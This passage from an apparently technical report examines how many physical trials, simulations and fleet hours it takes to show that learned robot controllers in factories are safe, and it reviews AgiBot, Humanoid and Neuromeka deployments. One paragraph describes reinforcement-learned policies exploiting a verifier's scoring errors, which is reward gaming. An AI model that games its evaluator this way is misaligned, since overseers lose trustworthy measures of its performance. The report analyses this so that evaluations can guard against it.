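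The clutter results may also reflect a specific fault in the simulation. In the full benchmark, four fine-tuned policies made 3,300 simulated clutter attempts with no violations. The simulated tableware may be harder to knock over than real tableware, or the operator may have counted events that the monitor's rules missed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the scenes matched only approximately and the scoring methods differed.

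Physics may also explain why success would transfer better than safety. Success depends largely on whether the policy recognises the right object and moves towards it, which a simulator can reproduce with good images. Whether a neighbouring glass falls over can depend on a few millimetres of clearance and the friction under its base.

A violation rate depends on how much the robot does, too. Peng and colleagues split it into two factors:

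violation rate = share of runs in which the robot touches a task object × share of those runs with a violation

Before fine-tuning, π0 touched a task object in 56.3% of simulated runs and violated a rule in 29.6% of those, for an overall violation rate of 16.7%. After fine-tuning, it touched an object in 95.8% of runs and violated a rule in 24.8% of those, for an overall rate of 23.8%. The overall rate rose because the policy touched objects in more runs, even though it violated rules less often when it did. Inaction may also partly explain GR00T's low violation count in real runs of the changed cabinet scenes, where it completed only 3 of 30 runs.

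### What this means for approving a policy

Suppose a plant had only the 90 simulated runs of the changed clutter scenes, none of which had a violation. If the runs were independent, a standard calculation would put the violation rate below 3.3% with 95% confidence. The rate on the real arm was 59%. The calculation is correct for the simulator, but more simulated runs would only have made the plant more confident in an estimate that was wrong for the real arm.

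A lack of violations in simulation is poor evidence for approving a policy unless someone has already compared simulated and real violations on similar tasks, including under changed conditions. For example, the walking policy that Muraccioli and colleagues tested broke its limits about three times as often on the physical robot as in simulation.

Safety violations in simulation can reveal hazards on the real robot. In *ManiGuard*, the GR00T policy sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. An engineer who sees this in simulation can retrain the policy or clear the area around the drawer before a physical trial. Some simulated violations will be false alarms, but a false alarm does much less harm to the plant than a missed hazard.

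These cases involved toppled household objects, and no person was in the scene. If a simulator can't predict when a cup will fall, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a worker's hand unless separate tests support them. Simulating the worker would also require a model of how people move around the robot.

### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Instead of assuming that the simulator is accurate, a plant can measure its error. Badithela and colleagues do this with a method called SureSim. They run the policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a randomly chosen subset on the real robot. With n paired scenes and N that are only simulated,

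estimate = average simulated score over all n + N scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n paired scenes

If a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes, but the robot succeeds 10 percentage points less often than the simulator in 60 scenes run on both, the estimated real success rate is 70%. Like the doubly robust estimator, this method corrects a model's prediction with its observed error. The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is inaccurate. Badithela and colleagues then compute a confidence interval that is valid for any number of runs, as long as scores have a known minimum and maximum.

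Simulated runs are cheap, so N can be large, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the n differences. Their variance is

Var(real − simulated) = Var(real) + Var(simulated) − 2ρ × SD(real) × SD(simulated)

where SD is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores in the same scene. Simulation helps only if this variance is smaller than Var(real), the variance the plant would face with real runs alone. If real and simulated scores vary equally, ρ has to be above 0.5.

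Badithela and colleagues tested the method on picking and placing objects with a Franka arm, using 60 paired trials and a 90% confidence level. The two policies were π0 and a diffusion policy, which generates movements by starting with random ones and gradually removing the noise.

| Test | Correlation (ρ) | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
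| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulated objects reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. More simulation can narrow the interval only so far, because uncertainty about the simulator's error remains. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated runs of π0, the interval barely shrank after about 5,000.

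In the third test, π0 performed so well, with an average real score of 0.98, that the real results barely varied. The simulator's errors were larger than the variation it was supposed to predict. The same problem would arise with harmful events, which should be rare for any policy worth considering. Suppose a policy causes harm in 1% of real runs, and the simulator shows harm in 3% of runs, but in scenes unrelated to those where the real harm occurs. The variance of the real results is about 0.010, while the variance of the differences between real and simulated results is about 0.039, so adding the simulation would make the estimate much less precise.

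The 0.09 from *ManiGuard* can't be used as ρ in this formula, because it compares rates across policies and scenes, while ρ compares individual scenes for one policy. The clutter task can still serve as an example. If the simulator never produces a violation, the simulated average is zero and each difference equals the real result. For the changed clutter scenes, the estimate would be 0 + 59% = 59%, which is correct but comes entirely from the real runs.

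The interval is valid only if the paired scenes and the extra simulated ones represent the same operating conditions. Badithela and colleagues had to take their extra objects from a public library of 3D models, since no large collection of real objects with matching models exists, and they removed types of object with no real counterpart. A plant that handles a dozen known parts could meet this condition more easily. It would still need physical trials to measure the simulator's error, so SureSim can't justify running the first trial, though it can reduce how many are needed.

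## How many physical trials a safety claim needs

Physical trials avoid the errors of logs and simulators because the candidate policy moves the real arm. However, ruling out rare harm takes many trials.

### Trials without a harmful event

Suppose a policy causes a harmful event with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

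(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 60 trials without a failure put an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate, and 299 lower it to 1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 7% for the same 299 trials, because it allows for much more variation in outcomes than a run with no failures shows.

A line that completes 1,000 cycles a day could run 299 trials in about seven hours. But a harm rate of 1% on that line would mean ten harmful events a day. To rule out more than one a year, the plant would need about 1.1 million cycles without harm, which would take about three years.

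### When some trials fail

If k of the n trials fail, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. One failure in 60 trials raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. The common shortcut of adding a multiple of the standard error to the observed failure rate is dangerous here because, like the bootstrap, it gives a bound of zero when no trials fail.

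*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials it takes to show that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. The calculation uses 90% confidence, which requires fewer trials than 95% would.

| Failures | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

Approving a policy can take thousands of trials if it is only slightly safer than the limit requires, but far fewer if it is much safer.

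GS and colleagues suggest adding trials if approval is still possible after the early results. Doing so breaks the guarantee of this bound, which holds only if n is fixed in advance. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing a test of 45 trials. If the evaluators respond to a failure by continuing to 77 trials, its chance of passing rises to 14.5%. Extending the test again to 105 trials, with two failures allowed, raises it to almost 18%. To show a harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence while tolerating one harmful event, a plant has to plan for 473 trials from the start.

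### Tests that can stop early

According to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), studies of robot manipulation usually run 10 to 60 physical trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. If a policy completes ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26%. The studies also mostly count completed tasks, so their trials may give no evidence about harm.

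Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test, which lets evaluators check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares a new policy with an old one by running them in pairs and scoring each run from 0 to 1. An evidence value starts at 1, and after each pair the evaluators multiply it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

They choose ξ, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair. When the evidence reaches 20, they conclude that the new policy is better. If it isn't better, the multiplier averages at most 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they check. With ξ = 0.5, for example, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough to pass 20.

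On data from an earlier study with five simulated tasks and five physical ones, the test needed 598 simulated runs instead of the planned 2,000, a 70% reduction, and 286 physical runs instead of 500. An older sequential method needed slightly fewer physical runs, 260. Much of the reduction from the planned number of runs came from giving partial credit for progress on the task. When runs were scored only as success or failure, the best sequential test needed 1,280 simulated runs and 376 physical ones.

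Early stopping can speed up rejection, since a plant can end the test at the first serious event, but it can't speed up approval when testing for rare harm. Any test that approves a policy after fewer than 299 clean trials has more than a 5% chance of approving one that causes harm in 1% of trials.

### From trials to hours

For a robot that runs continuously, a rate per hour is more useful than a probability per trial, and safety standards also define their classes by dangerous failures per hour. If harmful events occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT). After T hours without a harmful event, the 95% upper bound on λ is therefore about 3/T.

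It therefore takes about 3 million event-free hours to rule out a rate above one harmful event per million hours. One robot running round the clock would need 342 years, and 1,000 robots would need 125 days. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because 1,000 robots at exactly that rate would still cause almost nine harmful events a year.

### When the policy changes midway

After an update, the earlier test hours come from a policy that is no longer running. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

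If a company retrains its policy every month and restarts the count each time, 1,000 robots run for a total of 730,000 hours per version. The best bound the company can reach from those hours is about four events per million hours. To reach a bound of one event per million hours, it would need about 4,100 robots.

Reliability growth models are meant to avoid restarting testing after each fix. They extrapolate the trend in times between failures as programmers remove faults, to predict the reliability of the latest version. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times, because the common faults had been removed early and the remaining ones rarely caused failures.

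The same problem appears in a second paper from 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five fixes, and assumed that this trend would continue until the program had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They would have to remove 23 bugs to get there, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

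Both papers are about conventional software, where a repair often changes only a few lines. Retraining a neural network can change its response to every input, so there is even less reason to expect a smooth trend.

### The 1993 arguments against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli argue mainly that testing for very rare failures would take too long. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

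Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't avoid this testing by combining several moderately reliable programs. If three separately written programs vote on every output, each is wrong once in a million times, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli argue that testing for independence at such low rates requires the same testing the method is supposed to avoid. They cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. A factory has the same problem if it multiplies its policy's rate of dangerous commands by the failure rate of a safety function, since one dirty camera could affect both.

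Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior belief with new evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run t hours without failure will run another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a million more is 0.1%. An observer who believes after a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

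These arguments apply only partly to factory robots. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and moderately reliable if it fails once in a million hours. A large fleet can demonstrate a failure rate of about one per million hours, but a single plant has to decide whether to run the policy before it can collect that evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers taking a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper. They say what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is feasible.

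### Prior evidence, harder tests and larger fleets

One reply is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a limited prior belief, and the method then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that belief.

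Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a policy causes at most one harmful event per 10 million hours, and the plant requires at most one per million. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the belief sits just above the plant's limit, where a bad policy is hardest to detect. After x million clean hours, the confidence that the policy meets the limit is

0.9e^(−0.1x) / (0.9e^(−0.1x) + 0.1e^(−x))

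This reaches 95% after about 830,000 hours instead of 3 million. The 95% here is a degree of belief about the policy itself, unlike the 95% of a confidence bound. The saving is substantial for a fleet, but one robot would still need 95 years, and the 90% has to be justified. A company might cite its record. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, n successes in n earlier projects justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so eight good policies would give 90%. But showing that those eight were that good would have taken about 30 million clean hours per policy. According to the 2020 paper, some targets will remain too high to verify in practice, and naive attempts at caution can produce over-optimistic results.

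Another reply is to test faster. Butler and Finelli show that this can work for slow systems. A program that receives one input a day in service, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet their target, compared with 1.14 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. Tests on a physical robot can't be sped up this way, because a bent cable springs back at its own pace and moving the arm faster changes the forces. Simulation can run faster, but Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computer testing shifts the doubt to the test set-up and the method of judging each outcome.

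Engineers can also choose harder tests. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but software has no comparable scale of stress, so passing difficult cases doesn't prove that a program will handle easy ones. Littlewood and Strigini treat stress testing mainly as a way to find faults. It can also help bound the harm rate if the plant knows how often the difficult case occurs. Suppose 1% of connectors arrive crooked, and the plant stages 299 trials with crooked connectors and sees no harm. The harm rate with crooked connectors is then below 1%, so they cause harm in fewer than one in 10,000 cycles overall. Seeing that many crooked connectors in ordinary production would take about 30,000 cycles. These trials don't measure the risk from straight connectors or from problems that nobody thought to stage.

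Pooling hours across a fleet is the most effective response, provided all the robots run the same frozen policy under the conditions that the claim covers. But it multiplies the harm if the policy is bad. If the true rate were 100 harmful events per million hours, the 1,000 robots would cause about 300 in their 125 days. Fleet data can therefore justify expanding from ten robots to a hundred, but the decision to run the first robot needs other evidence.

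### Certificates for stated operating conditions

*CORE-RL* shows one way to test a policy by counting failures when trials are easy to run. GS and colleagues treat the policy as a sealed program from a supplier. A run counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds a set limit. This prevents a policy from passing by doing nothing, or by finishing quickly but dangerously.

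One study tested four training methods on three simulated tasks with an ant-like robot, a car and a simple point robot. It ran each policy 10,000 times under each set of conditions, and certification required 90% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%. Without added disturbances, only two of the twelve policies passed. One ant policy failed the task in 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. A car policy failed in 4.6% of runs but missed the certificate because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%.

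GS and colleagues then varied the sensor and motion errors over a grid of nine settings and divided the allowed 10% error rate among them, so that the certificates hold jointly. The point policy that passed under ideal conditions kept its certificate when they added random motion errors of up to 10% of the available range, but with sensor errors of 5% and perfect motion, it failed in 39% of runs. A certificate for this policy would therefore have to include the required sensor accuracy.

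The result also depends heavily on how harm is defined. For the best ant policy under small deliberate disturbances, the average bound was 3% with a safety budget of 100 per run. With a budget of 25, the limit used in training, it was 80%. The separate guarantee on reward was uninformative. The best point policy had an average reward of about 22, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −278.

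All of these runs were simulated, and GS and colleagues say the method still needs to be tested in real use. On a physical line with 1,000 cycles a day, testing one policy in all nine settings would take 90 days. A plant could show with 95% joint confidence that the harm rate is below 1% in every setting by running a smaller test of 517 trials per setting, or 4,653 in total, if none of them caused harm.

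### Independence, conditions and labels

GS and colleagues could reset their simulator to a new random state before every run, which made the runs independent. Physical trials are less independent because a worn gripper stays worn from one trial to the next, and connectors from one tray tend to share the same defect. If all ten connectors in a tray would give the same outcome, 300 trials contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Spreading the trials over trays, days and operators makes them less dependent on each other.

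The trials must also represent the conditions the robot will work in. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability depends on its environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Popov, in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, lets a car's probability of catastrophic failure per mile vary with conditions. A single count of all factory trials can hide such differences. If only 15 of 299 clean trials took place under night lighting, the bound for the night shift alone is 18%.

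Finally, a safety claim depends on correctly judging whether each trial was harmful. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers, which are people, rules or models that judge how well a robot behaved. Most studies check verifiers against human labels, but few report how often those labels are wrong. Automatic verifiers make errors that a person would easily avoid, such as scoring a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately, along with the number of independent runs in each condition and the agreement between two human labellers.

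Missed events weaken the bound. If a force monitor detects only half of all harmful contacts, 299 apparently clean trials show a harm rate below 2%, not 1%. Checking the monitor takes trials too, and one that detects all of 20 staged contacts could still miss up to 14% of harmful contacts. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of trials, even a perfectly safe policy has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without an alarm, so a person has to review the alarms.

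Reinforcement learning adds another risk because training rewards whatever the verifier scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. The connector policy described earlier got its basic reward from an image classifier. If the same classifier counted successes in the final test, it would probably repeat the errors that the policy had learned to exploit. Wan and colleagues propose scoring such policies with a panel of verifiers that were not used in training.

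### Making the first trials safe

A plant can reduce the harm from early trials without knowing how likely that harm is. Running the arm at a quarter of its normal speed cuts its kinetic energy to a sixteenth and gives the operator more time to stop it. Keeping people out of the fenced cell removes the risk of injury, and using dummy parts reduces the cost of a crushed connector.

About 60 such trials are useful for finding gross faults. A policy that does something harmful in 5% of trials has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 60. Engineers can also count events that would have been harmful in production, such as the arm entering a space where a worker would normally stand.

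However, these trials don't count towards the bound for normal production, because they change the conditions. A foam dummy doesn't jam like a real plug, and a slowed arm responds later than the arm the policy was trained on. Delayed actions can make a policy unreliable, as they did for one of GS and colleagues' car policies, even though it tolerated some random variation in the physics.

The plant should therefore change one condition at a time. For example, it could introduce real parts at low speed, then raise the speed with nobody in the cell, and only then let people near the robot, with separate safety functions active. It should set the number of trials and the reasons for stopping before each stage, and restart the count whenever the policy changes.

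Even a careful sequence like this will leave the plant far short of 3 million hours. One way to proceed, which Littlewood and Strigini describe in a 2011 paper, is to set a less demanding requirement for the start of a system's working life. They regard that as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the tests can prove.

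## What factory deployments of learned controllers have shown

Factories that already run learned controllers could provide the long operating records that a single plant can't. So far, most published results are success rates reported by the companies that make the robots, with almost no information about harm. The best-documented deployment used imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning.

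### AgiBot's robots at Longcheer

In November 2025 the Chinese robot maker AgiBot announced its first use of reinforcement learning on a production line, in a pilot with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer Technology. The company said that robots could learn new skills on the factory floor within "tens of minutes" and then complete 100% of their tasks over extended operation (The Robot Report, *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system*, 2025).

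The announcement didn't name the task. It mentioned precision manufacturing and robots that compensate for shifts in part position, which would fit an assembly job. It also left out the number of attempts, and a 100% success rate means little without that number. The setting is unclear too, since the article refers to an "active line" in one place and "near-production conditions" in another.

By April 2026, AgiBot's G2 robots were working on Longcheer's tablet line in Nanchang, picking up tablets, placing them in test fixtures with millimetre accuracy and sorting them afterwards. AgiBot (2026) reported a success rate above 99%, over 140 hours of cumulative operation and a downtime loss below 4%. It said the system used reinforcement learning, simulation and on-board AI, but did not explain which part of the job the robots had learned through reinforcement learning.

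At the reported 3,000 units per shift, a 1% failure rate would mean 30 failures per shift. The copy of the statement on the news agency AAP's website gives a success rate above 99.9%, which would mean at most three failures. Neither version includes the counts needed to show which rate is correct.

AgiBot then livestreamed the line for six days in June. Afterwards, AgiBot (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99%. Allowing for rounding, that implies four to nine failures, or one every 7 to 16 hours. If the tasks were independent, even nine failures would put the failure rate below 0.025% with 95% confidence, which is strong evidence of competence. But the statement doesn't define a task or a failure. The line produced 17,625 units, so each unit took nearly four tasks on average, and some of those tasks may have been very simple. The statement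 also doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

The operating hours are also hard to reconcile. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes the June run as round-the-clock "prototype validation" with eight robots, but six full days would be 144 hours, more than twice the reported 64. In July, AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026) reported a cumulative total of more than 64 hours, although the deployment had supposedly passed 140 hours in April. A cumulative total can't fall, so the two figures must measure different things.

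Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) reports that the first G2 robots have started handling trays on a chip-testing floor in Shanghai. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) describes a plan for dozens more at smartphone test stations. These sites could soon produce far more operating hours than any study, but outsiders will learn little about safety unless the companies publish what goes wrong.

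### Learning across a fleet and around the clock

AgiBot's researchers have published much more about a system that pools the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy on 652.5 hours of recorded data, about a third of it from failures. They then ran it on 16 two-armed robots, which uploaded data from their attempts to a central computer. The computer kept training the policy by reinforcement learning and sent the updated version back to all the robots.

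The eight tasks came from shops and kitchens, such as restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. The paper reports this as a 95% success rate, but the evaluators gave partial credit on the four longest tasks. Each step earned 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a retry or a minor flaw, and 0 for a failure. Those tasks averaged 0.91, which for a six-step task could mean about one retried step per attempt, or one failed step in every two attempts.

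Operators took over when they judged it necessary, but the paper doesn't report how often they did so. The policy learned from their corrections. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't explicitly model safety.

The robot maker Humanoid has its robots practise production tasks day and night. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, an undated company post, reports these results for policies that started from imitation learning:

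| Task | Robot time | Success rate | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings per hour |
| Handing bottles to a person | About 3 days | 80% to 98% | Up 85% |
| Lifting totes with both arms | About 4 days | 77.6% to 98.9% | 122 to 279 totes per hour |

These are large gains from a few days of practice. But Humanoid's target is 99.9%, and a 1.1% failure rate at 279 totes an hour still means about three failures an hour. The text doesn't include the number of attempts the percentages are based on, so readers can't compute a confidence bound. Humanoid also describes the round-the-clock training as a proxy for deployment, so no customer's output depended on it.

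In the post, Humanoid calls collisions and large forces "routine" and says exploration makes them worse. The arms yield when they hit something unexpected. If the force at the wrist passes a threshold, the robot stops and replays its recent commands in reverse to pull the arm back. The stop ends the attempt, so the policy learns to avoid triggering it. Humanoid reports that these stops became less frequent during training, but gives no rate per hour. A wrist sensor would miss an elbow pressing against someone, and in the handover task a person stands directly in front of the robot.

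During long training runs, the arm that wasn't doing the task slowly drifted out of position, and eventually the robot's movements began to oscillate. The policy plans its movements in short overlapping pieces, each of which has to begin where the last one left off. The reward didn't enforce this, so the pieces gradually lined up less well. Humanoid fixed this by adding a term to the training objective. An engineer who watched only the success rate could have missed the drift at first, although a drifting arm is an obvious hazard to anyone standing beside the robot.

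### The Neuromeka motor line

Kim and colleagues' study of Neuromeka's motor line gives the fullest account of a learned controller in a working factory. The controller's policies learned by imitation, but the team also tried reinforcement learning on the physical robot for cable insertion and soldering. Those trials damaged cables and soldering tips, the policies often settled on poor solutions, and training them took a lot of human help.

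A fixed program set the order of the steps in the cell and replayed taught motions wherever those were good enough. Learned controllers handled only three jobs: lining up the gripper with a motor, inserting a cable, and bringing the soldering iron to the joint. Each needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data. The robot used ordinary rules to catch some of their mistakes. If a sensor under the motor registered too much force, the robot pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again. If an insertion took too long, it discarded the cable and picked up another.

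The robot worked without a fence and produced 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes. That time excludes three stoppages, one for a jammed solder feeder and two because the operator forgot to load cables. Excluding safety pauses, a motor took 159 seconds on average, compared with 141 seconds for an experienced worker. Each motor has three cables, and the robot successfully inserted and soldered 322 of the 324.

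Both failures happened the same way. The cable tip caught on the edge of the hole, bent, and snapped in. While the cable was still vibrating, the success detector classified it as fully inserted and the program ended the step, but the cable then settled only partway in. The operator found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

Two failures in 324 operations imply a success rate per cable above 98.1% with 95% confidence, using the exact binomial bound. Both bad joints were on black cables, and each motor has only one black cable, so two motors were faulty. The lower bound for whole motors is therefore 94.3%. Both bounds assume independent attempts.

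The evidence about injury is much weaker. The paper doesn't report whether the robot ever touched anyone. If it didn't, 5.17 hours without a harmful contact rule out only rates above 0.58 per hour, or more than four per eight-hour shift. This estimate also assumes that every hour is equally risky, but most of the danger comes while someone is at the table. The operator had to load or unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes, or roughly 20 to 26 times in total. If none of those visits led to a contact, the probability of one per visit could still be as high as 11% to 14%.

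The neural monitor that slows or stops the arms should make the true risk much lower, but the run doesn't show by how much. Kim and colleagues mainly measured the monitor's effect on production time. Using recordings from the production of ten motors, they estimated that it added 9%, compared with 23% for a simpler rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 cm of the table.

They also calculated how hard the arms could hit someone at reduced speed. The right arm would carry up to 0.295 joules, which is below the limit they used for a hand (0.49 joules) but more than twice the limit for a face (0.11 joules). They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. That reasoning holds up for a standing adult, but less so for someone bending down to pick up a dropped cable.

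After the run, the team added checks for eight kinds of fault. One requires the success signal to last half a second before the program moves on, which would probably have prevented both failures. But the count of 322 out of 324 is from the version before these checks were added.

### What the reports disclose about harm

None of these reports counts harmful contacts or near misses, or even states that there were none.

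| Deployment or test | Amount of operation | Stops | Contacts and near misses | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot pilot, November 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AgiBot tablet line, April 2026 | Over 140 hours | Downtime below 4% | Not stated | "Minimal" |
| AgiBot livestream, June 2026 | Over 64 hours, 64,828 tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
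| Learning While Deploying | About 60 robot-hours per training run | Not stated | Not stated | Used in training, no count |
| KinetIQ Ascend | 3 to 5 days per task | Force stops, no count | Collisions "routine", no count | None in the bearing-ring tests |
| Neuromeka | 5 hours 10 minutes, 324 operations | Three stoppages, safety stops not counted | Not stated | Two repairs, plus help after stoppages |

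AgiBot's downtime figure could include many stops with different causes. Four percent of 140 hours is 5.6 hours, enough for more than 300 one-minute stops. Some may have been waits for parts, and others may have been protective stops because a worker's hand was in the way.

Reports also differ on how much human help the robots had. AgiBot's April statement describes "minimal human intervention", while CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) describes operation without any. The difference matters because a person can complete tasks that a weak policy fails. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watched every attempt while a robot learned three physical tasks, and took over when the policy failed. Together they completed 98% of 1,009 attempts, even though the policy's own success rate was low at first, so a factory could truthfully report 98%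 for a line that relied on such help.

The human intervention rate is not difficult to publish. The laboratory study *UniIntervene* (2026) reports it as a main result alongside success. Its reinforcement learning method needed 57% less intervention than an established one.

Companies also have little reason to publicise disappointing deployments. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) is an exception. It describes a learned packaging policy whose final success rates "did not meet expectations", and recommends measuring each sub-task separately. If most such deployments stay private, the published success rates will make learned controllers look more reliable than they are.

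### Policies that keep learning in production

If robots learn during production, the policy running a week later differs from the one the factory approved. AgiBot's 16-robot fleet received a new version every 50 training steps, and half of the updates reached a robot within 38 seconds. A line that doesn't learn continuously may also change its policy often, because retraining the G2 for a different product takes up to four hours, according to CnTechPost.

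Suppose 16 robots run around the clock and get a new policy every hour. A week without a harmful event gives 2,688 robot-hours of data, enough to put the average rate for that week below about 1.1 events per 1,000 hours. But that average covers 168 policies. The latest policy has run for at most 16 robot-hours, enough to rule out only rates above about 190 events per 1,000 hours, and the next policy has not run at all.

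Some updates make the policy worse, which makes pooling the hours harder to defend. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes AgiBot robots that improved a shared policy by imitating their own successful attempts, a form of supervised learning. With 96 robots, success at packing a phone and its accessories rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. With only eight robots, the updated policy did worse than the one it replaced, both on that task and on assembling a stool.

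A policy can also get worse before it improves. When Humanoid raised a policy's speed by a quarter, its average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 before further training restored it. A drop like this wastes some robot time during practice, but on a production line it would cause scrap and jams and give workers more reasons to reach into the cell.

A frozen policy avoids these problems, and every hour it runs without incident adds to the evidence that it is safe. However, it can't adapt until someone retrains it.

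A frozen policy's performance can also change, because conditions in the factory change. During training, Humanoid lets a frozen copy of the starting policy handle about 10% of attempts for comparison. In one run, the learning policy's reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen copy improved just as much, so the task had become easier for some reason other than training. It could just as well have become harder, so a plant with a frozen policy still has to track its failure rate.

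In Radi and colleagues' experiment, the robots ran an approved policy while a new one learned from their logs and took over only after passing its own tests. A plant can keep some of the benefits of learning this way, but the process is slower, and a line that changes products every day may need its next policy before tests of the last one are finished.

AgiBot's blog post *Learning while Deploying* (2026) presents deployment as part of training. Humanoid plans to let its robots keep learning at customer sites, where each rescue by a supervisor would count as a failure to avoid. That could reduce the failures that supervisors notice, but the policy would not learn from near misses that nobody sees.

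## Safety systems that limit the robot whatever the policy does

A policy that changes every month never builds up enough harm-free hours to show that it is safe. Safety engineers therefore assume that the policy may command any movement the arm can make, and they limit the harm such a movement can do. Evidence about a fence or a stopping distance then remains valid after retraining, provided the arm, the tools and the layout stay the same.

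If a policy that normally carries connectors across a table suddenly swings the arm at full speed towards where a worker usually stands, the outcome depends on which protection the cell has.

### Fences and interlocks

A fence keeps workers out of the arm's reach, though the arm can still hit equipment inside the fence, such as a clamp. An interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Where there is no gate, light curtains (rows of beams across an opening) and pressure-sensitive mats stop the robot when someone enters. OSHA's manual also describes limiting devices that stop the arm at the edge of a set space. These work independently of the robot's programs, so a bad policy can't override them.

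A fence protects only the people outside it, and it has to be solid enough to stop a part that the gripper drops in mid-swing. It does not protect the clamp. The man who died in Goseong was already inside when someone restarted the machine. Technicians who need to be inside while the robot moves hold a three-position switch. The arm moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard.

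### Speed and separation monitoring

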